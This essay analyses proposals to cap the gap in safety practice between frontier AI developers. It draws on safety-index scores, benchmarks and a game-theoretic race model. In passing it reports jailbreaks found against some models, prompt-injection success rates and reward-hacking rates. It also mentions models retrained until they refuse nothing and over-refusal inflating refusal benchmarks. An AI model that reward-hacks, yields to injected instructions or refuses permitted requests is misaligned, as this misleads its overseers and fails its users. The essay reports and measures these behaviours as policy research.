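# Limiting the gap in safety practice between competing AI developers

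## What it would mean to cap the safety gap between AI developers

The companies that build the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, largely decide for themselves how hard to test a model before release, how well to guard it against theft and what to do when it misbehaves. The safety gap is the difference in safety practice between the most and least careful developers. A cap would forbid any developer from falling more than a set distance behind the most careful ones. An outside body (a regulator, auditor, standards body, buyer or insurer) would have to enforce it.

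The case for such a rule starts with the fact that safety testing takes time, so a developer that skips it can release sooner. In *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom*, Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the state's RAISE Act on frontier AI, imagines Company A testing for six months while Company B tests for three and launches first. Company A loses market share, so it tests its next model for three months, and the one after that for two. The example is hypothetical, and Bores uses it to support his own bill. But *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) had already described the same mechanism, arguing that competition can push developers to deploy unsafe systems even though this serves nobody's interest.

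Developers also make this argument about themselves. Anthropic rewrote its main safety policy in February 2026, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI, gives the company's main reason. If Anthropic slowed down to put safeguards in place while others did not, it would fall behind, and less responsible firms could take the lead. That may well be true, but a company that simply wanted more freedom would give the same reason, and an outsider cannot easily tell which motive is behind the change.

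Customers can quickly move to a rival. Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, and the department cut its use of them. Within hours, OpenAI announced a deal to supply classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). OpenAI says it shares many of Anthropic's concerns, and the dispute was over permitted uses rather than testing, so it only partly illustrates the problem.

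### What safety practice consists of

Safety practice has several parts, and a developer can be strong on one and weak on another.

Dangerous-capability tests assess what harm a model could enable, such as whether it could help a person with only basic technical training make a known biological weapon. Security mainly means protecting the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, because a thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's restrictions. Deployment safeguards limit what users can get out of a released model. For example, the developer might train the model to refuse requests for weapon instructions, then have a red team of specialists try to trick it into answering.

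Incident reporting means telling the authorities when something goes wrong. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to report a serious incident that affects critical infrastructure within two days, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Governance covers a company's internal arrangements, such as who answers for risk and whether employees can report problems without losing their jobs.

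Many developers publish a frontier safety framework, a policy on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. The LessWrong forum thread *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quotes a plain version of the idea, in which mitigations Y must be in place if a model has capability X, and the company will delay the model if they are not ready. OpenAI's framework has a "High" threshold for biology that roughly matches the weapons example above, and the company commits not to deploy a model that reaches it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk.

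These documents already differ. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared the twelve frameworks that companies had published by December 2025. All twelve describe deployment safeguards. Nine define capability thresholds, eight include conditions for halting development, and seven promise tests that try to draw out everything the model can do. However, METR compared only the texts, and making a promise is easier than keeping it. The texts also change. Anthropic replaced the policy in METR's table within three months, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has a separate appendix for commitments related to competitors.

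### A floor, a cap and full uniformity

People who call for "common standards" can mean any of three rules, which have quite different effects. Suppose an external body could reduce all of the practices above to one score out of 10, and that three invented developers, Alder, Birch and Cedar, score 9, 6 and 2. The gap between the highest and lowest scores is 7 points.

A floor is a fixed minimum that every developer must meet, whatever the others do. With a floor of 4, Cedar has to climb two points, while Alder and Birch need do nothing. Bores argues for a floor by analogy with New York's data-security law, which requires companies that hold consumer data to maintain reasonable protections and lets the attorney general sue those that do not. A floor stops the slide from six months of testing to three to one, since nobody may go below the minimum. But it does not constrain developers above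 the minimum, so Alder could cut its practice from 9 to 4 and still comply. If Alder stays at 9, it bears five points' worth of cost and delay that Cedar does not.

A cap on the gap closes part of that space. Its main attraction is that it limits how far a careless developer can undercut a careful one. If no developer may score more than 3 points below the leader, and Alder leads with 9, the minimum score is 6. Birch just meets it, and Cedar must raise its score by 4 points, twice as much as under the floor. A cap is a relative standard, a requirement defined by what the best performers already achieve. If Alder improves to 10, the minimum rises to 7 without a regulator rewriting the rule.

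The line can also fall, because a cap places no requirements on the leader. Suppose Alder drops to 5. Birch, at 6, now leads, and the line falls to 3, which leaves Cedar one point short. If Birch then slips to 5 as well, the line falls to 2 and Cedar complies without improving. The gap has shrunk from 7 points to 3 and all three developers comply, but the average score has fallen from 5.7 to 4. This is levelling down, in which the gap narrows because the careful developers relax.

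A cap with no floor underneath it has no defence against this. A regulator can combine the two rules. If *F* is the floor, *L* the best score in the field and *d* the permitted distance, the lowest lawful score is the larger of *F* and *L* − *d*. With the numbers above:

| Scores of Alder, Birch, Cedar | Best score | Minimum under a floor of 4 | Minimum under a cap of 3 | Minimum under both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
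| 9, 6, 2 | 9 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| 5, 6, 2 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 5, 5, 2 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 4 |

The floor has no effect while Alder scores 9, but it sets the minimum once the best score drops below 7. All three developers could still level down to 4, but the floor limits how far they can drop.

Full uniformity is a cap of zero, so every developer must have the same score. Three developers at 2 would satisfy the rule as well as three at 9. Uniformity also makes it awkward to try anything new, since a developer that finds a better safeguard must either give it up or wait until all its rivals adopt it. A floor that applies to every developer still lets their practice differ a good deal above it.

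Besides levelling down, a cap could be unfair because the richest company's spending can set everyone else's obligations. David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's science and technology council, has attacked the legislation proposed by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on similar grounds. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, reports that he called it "regulatory capture" and argued that big labs can absorb the fixed costs while makers of small custom models cannot. Sacks was talking about fixed rules such as mandatory audits. Under a cap, other developers' costs would rise whenever the leader chose to spend more. The usual reply, which is fair, is that smaller models carry risks too, especially those that anyone can download and modify. But this supports some minimum for small developers better than it supports tying them to the leader.

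AI governance already has looser relative standards. Signatories of the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI, 2025) accept that appropriate measures will often mean adopting "at least the state of the art", unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out systemic risk. This pushes laggards, the developers whose practice is well behind the best, to catch up. But the code sets no maximum gap, so nobody could say whether Cedar at 5 is in breach.

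### What any cap needs

A cap on the safety gap between developers needs a measure of safety practice, a reference point to compare developers against, someone to check where each developer stands, and a consequence for those that fall too far behind. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) proposes a similar list for regulation in general: processes for setting standards, ways for regulators to see inside development, and mechanisms to ensure compliance. A cap on the gap also needs a reference point because it is a relative rule.

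The effect of a cap depends on the score used as its reference point. If the minimum is set relative to the best developer's current score, that company can raise everyone's obligations on its own by improving. It can also lower them by relaxing, but only until its score falls to the runner-up's. An average of the top few scores would be steadier. A regulator could also use the best score any developer has ever reached, so that the minimum wouldn't fall when developers relaxed their practices. However, a practice that turned out to be useless would then stay in the requirement until someone removed it.

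Checking developers' safety practices is currently the weak point. Much of the testing still happens inside the companies that build the models, as Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* described in November 2026. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) proposed embedded evaluators, outside staff with employee-like access who verify that a company keeps its safety commitments, much as some bank supervisors work alongside the bank's own employees. Anthropic committed itself to this and OpenAI followed. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* welcomed the commitment but reported that the labs are not giving the full access they promised, partly because they have intellectual property to hide. Mowshowitz also doubts that anyone can specify a risk report that a determined company could not game. If he is right,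 a cap that relied on such reports would measure how well developers write them rather than how safely they work.

A consequence can come from the law or from the market, and three tools outside direct regulation each supply some of the four requirements.

Market discipline is pressure on a firm from customers, investors, insurers and staff, who can impose consequences without a legal order. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and that those companies then take much more interest in the practice. He has an obvious stake in this account, and in the same essay he calls the race to the bottom "very real". Market discipline also depends on what outsiders can see. Customers complain when a model is unreliable and the developer hurries to fix it, as the LessWrong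 essay *Don't rely on a race to the top* points out, but they are unlikely to notice that a company skipped a biological-weapons test.

Benchmarking means scoring developers on common measures and publishing the comparison. It provides the measure and reference point for a cap, but the lowest-scoring developer faces no consequences unless a buyer or regulator acts on the results.

Certification is a formal statement by an outside assessor that a developer meets a standard. It provides someone to check developers' safety practice and usually a way to measure it. When the standard is fixed, as it tends to be, certification sets a minimum level of safety practice. Anderljung and colleagues thought that voluntary certification might help but would probably not be enough without government backing, such as a supervisory authority that can sanction companies or a licence that developers need before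 they deploy.

Antitrust law is one obstacle to an agreement among the developers themselves, since rivals who agree on how fast to move or what to withhold from the market risk an investigation. AI labs fear this, according to the legal publication Lawfare. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that leaders at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have nonetheless discussed an industry standards body that would test models before release.

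### Why the evidence is indirect

No government, standards body or industry group appears to operate an explicit cap on the safety gap between AI developers, and the proposals in circulation in late 2026 are of other kinds. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) discusses several proposals for slowing down a leading lab, including minimum shares of computing power for customers and for published safety research (70 and 25 percent in one example), a nine-month lag on the models a lab may use for its own AI research, and a ceiling on the hazard a lab may create each month. These limits are fixed, so a lab could obey them without knowing what its rivals do.

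Amodei's plan for legislation similarly includes safety thresholds that companies must meet before they advance their models further, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). He also wants any federal bill to set minimum standards that individual states may exceed. Even minimum standards are scarce in the United States, where AI legislation had "largely stalled" by the end of November 2026, according to Stanton's *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026).

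Whether a cap would work has to be judged from indirect evidence. Measurements of developers' practice can show how wide the gap is and whether anyone scores it reliably enough to attach a penalty. Formal models predict what profit-seeking firms would do under a given rule. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), for example, finds that one lab's restraint achieves much less than a rule that binds every lab. These predictions are only as good as the models' assumptions about what firms want and know.

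Experiments that put people in a simplified race can isolate causes. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who lagged in the race chose the unsafe option more readily. This bears directly on a cap, although "lagging" refers to position in the race rather than to safety, and participants, unlike developers, have no board, shareholders or regulator.

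The record of markets covers real AI companies under real pressure, but many things change at once, so causes are hard to separate. Existing AI laws and standards bodies show which powers someone already holds and has used, but only over a few years at most. Other industries have used ratings, certificates and relative standards for much longer, so their results are firmer, but it is unclear how well they apply to AI. Agreements among states have a long history of inspection and of one side relaxing because the other did, but they are the least similar to the AI case. A state that breaks a treaty usually has no authority above it, whereas a government can fine an AI company or shut it down.

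## How wide the gap is and how well it can be measured

Capping the gap requires a score for every developer. The closest thing to one is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades companies on how responsibly they develop and release AI. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, biotechnology and nuclear weapons. The latest edition of the index, the fourth since late 2024, came out in July 2026 and grades nine companies on evidence up to 3 June.

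The institute's staff collect evidence on 37 indicators, such as whether outsiders can test a model before release. The indicators fall into six domains. Risk assessment covers testing for dangerous capabilities, and current harms covers safety test results, privacy, incidents and military use. Safety frameworks covers published policies, and existential safety covers plans for controlling systems that match or exceed human abilities. Governance and accountability is mostly about company structure and whistleblowing. Information sharing covers what companies disclose and how they respond to proposed regulation. Seven outside experts, most of them academics, then grade the companies in the domains they know.

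The grades follow the US school scale, on which an F is worth 0 points, a C 2, an A 4 and an A+, the highest grade, 4.3. Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+. Mistral, a French company that the institute had not graded before, came last with 0.33, an F. The gap between them is 2.33 points.

The table below adds the earlier scores, from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index 2024* (2024) and the summer and winter 2025 editions of its *AI Safety Index*. The first two editions list Z.ai, a Chinese developer, as Zhipu AI.

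| Company | 2024 | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Answered the 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.13 | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 | Yes |
| OpenAI | 1.32 | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 1.55 | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 | Yes |
| Meta | 0.65 | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 | Yes |
| Z.ai | 1.11 | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | 0.98 | 0.87 | No |
| xAI | 0.75 | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 | No |
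| DeepSeek | – | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 | No |
| Mistral | – | – | – | 0.33 | No |

The same three companies have led in every edition, and in 2026 the largest gap between adjacent companies (0.69) is between Google DeepMind in third place and Meta in fourth. The width of the gap also depends on the domain. Grades in governance run from B to F, but those in existential safety run only from D+ to F, because the reviewers found no credible plan at any company. Capping the gap in existential safety would therefore only require the lowest-graded companies to catch up with a D+.

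Mistral's last place is weak evidence against the view that regulation will close the gap. Mistral is the top developer in the EU, which is a leader in AI regulation, yet it has published no safety framework, and the institute notes that its leaders play down the risks of the most advanced models. The missing framework doesn't fully explain the ranking, because Mistral's model also did worst on all four sets of safety tests that the institute uses. The evidence is weak because it comes from one company in one edition, and because the EU's rules also apply to foreign developers that offer their models there.

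### Whether the gap has widened

Between Winter 2025 and Summer 2026 the distance from best to worst grew from 1.69 to 2.33 points, but part of this is simply the arrival of Mistral. Comparing the same companies over time gives a fairer picture. These gaps are calculated from the published scores:

| Companies compared | 2024 | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI | 1.48 | 1.58 | 1.57 | 2.01 |
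| The same five and Z.ai | 1.48 | 2.02 | 1.57 | 2.01 |
| The same six and DeepSeek | – | 2.27 | 1.65 | 2.19 |
| The same seven and Alibaba Cloud | – | – | 1.69 | 2.19 |

The gap has widened by about half a point since the first edition and by the same amount since the third, but different companies were responsible for each increase. Among the six companies present throughout, the lowest score was 0.65 in both 2024 and 2026, first for Meta and now for xAI. All of the growth over the full period therefore came from the top, where Anthropic rose from 2.13 to 2.66, with nearly all of that rise happening by summer 2025.

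Since Winter 2025, scores have changed mainly among the lower-scoring companies. The top three fell by 0.07 or less, while xAI lost 0.52, DeepSeek 0.55 and Z.ai 0.24, and Meta gained 0.22. The average for the eight companies fell from 1.56 to 1.39. The gap between the best and worst scores depends on only two companies. A steadier measure, the average of the top three minus the average of the other five, rose from 1.28 to 1.48, less than half the increase in the best-to-worst gap.

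The dip in Winter 2025 is probably partly an artefact. In that edition DeepSeek gained 0.65 and Z.ai 0.50, while Meta and xAI moved by 0.06 or less. The institute had just begun giving its reviewers a summary of Chinese law, to correct for a method built around voluntary disclosure, which is less common in China. It had also added two reviewers, one based in Beijing. DeepSeek and Z.ai fell back in the next edition, although reviewers still received the summary. DeepSeek's actual practice is unlikely to have nearly tripled in quality within five months and then lost most of the gain.

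Without the Chinese companies, the gap hardly changed over the first three editions, then jumped when xAI's score fell. In summer 2025 the Future of Life Institute reported that the gap between firms was widening. The gap in its scores did widen, but among the companies it had graded before, nearly all of the change came from Zhipu AI.

Total scores can also hide levelling down in a single practice. A human uplift trial measures how much a model helps people to do something dangerous. In summer 2025 Anthropic was the only company running such trials for biological risks. By winter the reviewers were marking it down for having none in its latest round of tests, and in 2026 no company had run one on the flagship model that the institute assessed. The gap on this indicator has closed because the leader stopped. Anthropic may have had good reasons, such as relying on other evidence, but a cap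 on the gap would have allowed this whatever the reason.

### What goes into a grade

For each domain, the reviewers receive a grading sheet that lists the evidence on every company by indicator. They give each company one letter grade for the whole domain, using fixed descriptions of the grades. In risk assessment, for example, a C means partial assessments with little external input, and an F means no credible assessment. The institute averages the reviewers' grades within each domain and then averages the six domain grades.

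The instructions set no fixed weights within a domain, so one reviewer can grade current harms mainly on test results and another mainly on lawsuits. This lets experts use their judgement, but it makes the result hard to reproduce. The individual grades are confidential, so outsiders can't see how far the reviewers disagreed.

Companies control most of the evidence. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often cannot tell whether a company has poor safety practices or just discloses little, and that it has to assume official reports are truthful. It cannot assess spending on the security of model weights because companies rarely publish it. A cap based on this score would therefore not stop a developer from neglecting security.

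Information sharing has ten of the 37 indicators, but it counts for only a sixth of the total because the six domains are weighted equally. Removing it changes the gap little. If each published letter stands for the range up to the next letter, Anthropic's average over the other five domains is about 2.5 and Mistral's is between 0.2 and 0.3, a gap of 2.2 to 2.3 points. Disclosure has more influence through those five domains, where reviewers can only reward what a company has made public.

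The institute sent all nine companies a survey of 35 questions on matters they rarely publish, such as whistleblowing and outside testing. The five that replied, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai, were also the five highest scorers. In Winter 2025 the five that replied were also the top five, but with xAI in place of Meta. xAI then stopped answering and fell from fourth to seventh, while Meta started answering and rose from sixth to fourth.

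Answering is itself one of the ten indicators in information sharing, but with equal weights it could add no more than 0.07 to a company's overall score. The rest must come from the extra evidence, or from companies being more willing to report when they have something good to report. The two companies' conduct also changed. Meta published a more detailed framework, and reviewers criticised xAI over reports that its Grok model had mass-produced sexual images of children.

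The institute's own campaigning is a further reason for caution. One indicator records whether a company answered the institute's survey, and another whether it endorsed the institute's October 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it is safe. A third rewards support for AI safety regulation. When the institute published its summer 2025 scores, its president, Max Tegmark, said that self-regulation was not working and that the only solution was legally binding standards. Independent reviewers award the grades, and xAI's and Mistral's poor test results do not depend on anyone's politics. But a company facing a fine would contest a score that depends partly on whether it endorsed the institute's statement.

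Averaging can also hide what readers care about most. The reviewers criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening their pledges to pause, which some of the companies had made conditional on what rivals do. One wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) focused mainly on these weakened pledges. Yet Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from C+ to B- in the same edition. The reviewers gave the new framework credit for being more detailed. A reader who saw only the grade would conclude that the company's commitments had become stronger.

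### How large a difference has to be before it means something

Z.ai beat Alibaba Cloud by 0.01 points, which is a meaningless difference. To judge the other differences, it helps to know how much one reviewer can change a score. The winter edition required at least three reviewers for each domain. With three, a reviewer who grades a company one full letter lower in one domain lowers its overall score by 0.06. A reviewer who does this in all six domains lowers it by 0.33, or by 0.14 if all seven experts grade every domain.

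The successive gaps between Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral are 0.22, 0.18 and 0.14. One unusually strict reviewer could produce any of these, or the 0.27 gap between OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Anthropic's 0.38 lead over OpenAI is probably real, since Anthropic has been first in all four editions by at least 0.36. The divide between the top three and the rest is probably real too.

Letter grades add to the problem, because a small change in score can move a company across a boundary. OpenAI's score fell from 2.31 to 2.28, which dropped it from C+ to C in the scorecard because a C+ starts at 2.3, though the text of the same report still gives it a C+. The scale is also uneven at the bottom, where moving from F to D- is worth 0.7 points and moving from D- to D is worth 0.3. A reviewer's doubt about whether a weak company has done anything at all therefore affects the score more than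 doubt between a B and a B+. This makes the score noisiest at the low end, where a cap on the gap would operate.

If a regulator had adopted these scores and required every company to be within 1.5 points of the leader, the minimum in Winter 2025 would have been 1.17. xAI scored exactly 1.17 and would have complied. Z.ai would have missed by 0.05 and Meta by 0.07, and either could have changed places with xAI if one reviewer had scored a couple of domains more generously. In Summer 2026 xAI would have fallen short by half a point, which is more than one reviewer could have caused. Scores like these can support a finding that a company is far behind, but not a finding that it narrowly met or missed the minimum.

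### What happens when outsiders test the models

Benchmarks, which give every model the same questions or tasks, don't depend on a company's willingness to publish. The institute includes four collections of them in the current harms domain. Stanford's HELM Safety tests for resistance to harmful requests and for social bias, among other things. Its AIR-Bench measures how often a model refuses requests that regulations or company policies forbid. TrustLLM, from a large group of research institutions, covers truthfulness, privacy, fairness and ethics as well as safety. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, averages six tests of traits such as honesty under pressure into a score where lower is better. There were no results for Meta's flagship model.

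| Company | Overall index score | HELM Safety | AIR-Bench | TrustLLM | Center for AI Safety (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 34.8 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.58 | 42.3 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 57.7 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 54.5 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 56.3 |
| xAI | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 47.1 |
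| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 60.2 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 69.3 |

Anthropic and OpenAI do well throughout and Mistral is always last. Among the other developers, the order bears little relation to the overall score. Alibaba Cloud has the best result on HELM Safety and Z.ai has the best on AIR-Bench, although both received an F for risk assessment and neither has published a safety framework. xAI beats Google DeepMind on the Center for AI Safety's tests. These results are part of the overall score, which explains some of the agreement between them. On TrustLLM, seven of the eight models are within 0.05 of one another, so a cap on the gap in that measure would have almost no effect.

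Benchmark results contain errors of their own. Google's model scored 0.00 on the part of HELM Safety that tests for social bias, most likely because it gave its answers in a format the scoring could not match. Its published average of 0.87 is consistent only with leaving that test out, and including the zero would lower it to 0.70. Mistral's average does include its score of 0.14 on the same test. Leaving that out would raise Mistral's average from 0.67 to 0.81, level with Z.ai. On AIR-Bench, Google's average is lower than all four of its category scores, which cannot be right if the categories make up the whole test. These errors do little harm in a table for general readers, but any of them could determine whether a company is in breach of a cap.

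Larger differences appear when testers attack a model. FAR.AI, a security research non-profit, ran the same set of attacks on four leading models and reported the results in *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026). It looked for universal jailbreaks, which are reusable ways of getting past a model's safeguards that work on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a category. It found hundreds for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5, and none for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. By its estimate, breaking the strongest models costs more than a hundred times as much as breaking the weakest. These figures come from FAR.AI's own announcement, and a different set of attacks might show a smaller difference. But on HELM Safety, Grok and Gemini were only about a tenth behind the leaders, so ordinary tests can make safeguards look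 much more alike than they are.

The ranking can also reverse from one test to the next. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports results from a tracker run by Gray Swan, an AI safety start-up. The tracker has 17 benchmarks of how models behave as agents, meaning when they carry out tasks on their own. It measures reward hacking, where a model cheats to get a good score without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this 0.8 percent of the time and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8 percent. The tracker also measures prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the best result, with attackers succeeding 2.3 percent of the time within 15 attempts, compared with 94.3 percent for an open model from Nvidia. Because Google's good and bad results come from different models, it is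 unclear what its score as a company should be.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT, scores companies out of 100 only on what they disclose about their models. *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026), in the Brazilian magazine Exame, reports that the average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The researchers had changed the criteria and added companies, so the fall may overstate the change in behaviour. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14 each. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were in the middle. Meta and DeepSeek scored poorly even though both have released models that anyone can download.

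The researchers ask many questions about training data and computing power, which have little to do with catastrophic risk, so it isn't surprising that the leaders differ. The difference does suggest that the Future of Life Institute's top three did not earn their places through general openness. xAI is the only company that does badly on almost every measure. It is near the bottom on the institute's overall score and on transparency, and its model was the cheapest of the four for FAR.AI to break and cheated on half of Gray Swan's reward-hacking tests. Agreement between such different measures is better evidence of a real gap than any single score.

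### Written policy, reported practice and tested behaviour

Some of these instruments compare what companies have written down, others what companies report doing, and the rest how the finished models behave. A cap could in principle use any of them.

Written policy is the easiest to compare. Anyone can repeat METR's count of which terms the published frameworks contain, and the law could require the missing ones. But the institute's reviewers found that xAI's framework sets thresholds without a procedure linking a breach to a decision about release, which makes the thresholds "effectively non-binding". A limit on the gap in written policy would make the documents converge, and a lagging developer could comply by copying the leader's.

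Reported practice is closest to what a cap is meant to limit, since it covers how long a company tests, who checks the results and what happens inside the company before release. Outsiders also see least of it. Only OpenAI disclosed how its outside testing relates to its own internal use of a model. It said the testing finished only after a period of broad internal use, and the reviewers criticised it for this. Companies that disclosed nothing may do the same or worse, and a cap that relied on self-reporting would penalise the one that answered. A cap on practice would therefore require inspectors with access to the companies, but the institute found hardly any genuinely independent review of the developers' safety tests.

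Tested behaviour suits a cap on the gap best, because outsiders can test a released model without the developer's help and repeat each other's tests. FAR.AI has published a minimum standard alongside its rankings, which lists publicly known attacks that a leading model should withstand. FAR.AI says that passing it does not make a model secure.

FAR.AI's results are hard to turn into a cap because no attack in the set worked on the two best models. They show only that breaking those models costs more than FAR.AI spent trying. A limit on the distance from the leader requires a figure for the leader, and here that figure would depend on the tester's budget. This problem is smaller for the tests that give a percentage. A regulator could require, for example, that attackers succeed against any model at most 10 percentage points more often than against the best one.

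A cap on tested behaviour would also leave out theft of model weights, internal use before release and how a company treats staff who raise concerns. It would work less well for models with published weights, because the version in use may not be the one that passed the test. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral release the full weights of their most advanced models without safeguards that resist tampering, so a user can retrain one of these models until it no longer refuses anything.

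### Raising the score without improving safety

The web version of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) lists ways for each company to improve future scores "with relatively modest effort". The institute wants to encourage better practice, and some of the advice is demanding. In summer 2025, though, it advised four of the seven companies, including Anthropic, to publish a full whistleblowing policy. Anthropic has since done so, which benefits its employees because they can now hold the company to the text. But writing and publishing a policy is much easier for a company than delaying a product by three months, and a company that mainly wants points will start with the easiest ones.

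Meta is an example of how far a company's conduct can diverge from its policy. The reviewers thought its whistleblowing policy reasonable, but marked the company down for enforcing an agreement that barred a person from criticising it. They could do this because journalists had reported the case. Without such reporting, reviewers can judge only the policy.

Test results are open to the same pressure. AIR-Bench measures the share of forbidden requests that a model refuses, so a model that refused everything would get full marks. Z.ai's model has the highest AIR-Bench result of the eight. It also scored 0.46 on a part of HELM Safety that checks whether a model stays helpful while avoiding harm, and no other model scored below 0.75. Refusing too readily could explain both results, but the model also let through more plainly harmful requests than most, so overcaution can't be the full explanation.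 A cap based on AIR-Bench alone would reward that model and penalise a more useful one.

Attaching a penalty to the score makes these problems worse. At present a poor grade brings some bad press, and four of the nine companies did not answer the survey. Under a cap, a company just below the line would have a strong reason to get over it in the quickest way, whether by publishing another document, training its model on the published test questions or submitting a more cautious version for testing. Testers can make this harder by keeping some questions secret, changing them often and testing the version that customers use. The bodies behind crash-test and hygiene ratings have long faced similar problems. However, a company that fails a secret test cannot check whether the test was fair.

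## What economic and game-theoretic models predict

Even with a perfect measure of safety practice, a limit on the gap could fail because developers would change their behaviour in response. Economists and game theorists predict such responses by specifying what each firm wants, what it knows and what it can do. Their results are exact, but each depends on a few assumptions that may not fit AI companies.

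### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first truly powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, finishes first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI then works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The other teams' precautions have no effect on the risk because those teams never finish.

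A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, the front-runner is ahead by 0.2, and enmity is 0.8. If the front-runner chooses complete safety, the pursuer can win with a safety level just under 0.8. Its expected payoff is then almost 0.8, compared with 0.2 if it lets the front-runner win. So the pursuer chooses the lower safety level, and the front-runner has to reduce its own safety to stay ahead.

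The undercutting stops when the pursuer no longer gains from it. If the front-runner's safety is *s* and its lead is Δ, the pursuer has to go below *s* − Δ to win. Otherwise it gets (1 − *e*)*s*, where *e* is the enmity. The pursuer therefore gains from undercutting only while *s* − Δ > (1 − *e*)*s*, or *s* > Δ/*e*. The highest safety level the front-runner can hold is Δ/*e*, or 1 if the lead is larger than the enmity. Here it is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. To win, the pursuer would have to go below 0.05, and it already gets 0.05 by losing. The front-runner therefore wins with a safety level of 0.25, which leaves a 75 percent chance of disaster.

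The race is safer when the leading team is further ahead and more dangerous when there is more enmity between teams. If every team knows the others' capabilities, adding teams also makes the race more dangerous, because the top two are likely to be closer together.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that the winner loses everything in a disaster, which is why the front-runner wants to be as safe as it can be without losing the race. A company that expected other people to bear most of the harm would choose less safety than Δ/*e*, even with no close rival. The model also has a single finish line, whereas real developers release new AI systems every few months, and a losing developer's system can do damage too.

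### Adding a cap to the race

Armstrong and colleagues did not consider regulation. The following extension adds a cap to their model, and its results are not in their paper.

Let *d* again be the permitted distance between the two developers' safety levels. To win, the pursuer has to undercut the front-runner's safety level by more than the lead, Δ. If *d* is smaller than Δ, the pursuer cannot do this within the rules, so the front-runner can choose complete safety and still win, which is its best possible outcome. If *d* is larger than Δ, the pursuer can win within the rules, and the front-runner's safety falls to Δ/*e*, as it does without a cap.

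With a cap of 0.15 on the safety gap and a lead of 0.2, the winner's safety rises from 0.25 to 1. If the lead shrinks to 0.1, the same cap has no effect. The front-runner starts at a safety level of 1, and the pursuer drops to 0.89 and overtakes it. The front-runner drops to 0.98 to get back in front, the pursuer drops to 0.87, and so on until the front-runner reaches 0.125. Their safety levels never differ by more than about 0.11, so both developers reduce safety without exceeding the cap.

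A closer race requires a tighter cap on the gap in safety practice, and a tight cap requires more precise measurement than existing scores provide. A regulator would also need to know how much safety a given capability lead is worth, which nobody has measured.

A floor works differently because the pursuer can't go below the minimum safety level *F*, so the front-runner can hold *F* + Δ without any danger of losing. The floor starts to help once it is above the level the pursuer would otherwise have to drop to, which is 0.05 in the first example. From there, each increase in the floor raises the winner's safety by the same amount, up to 1.

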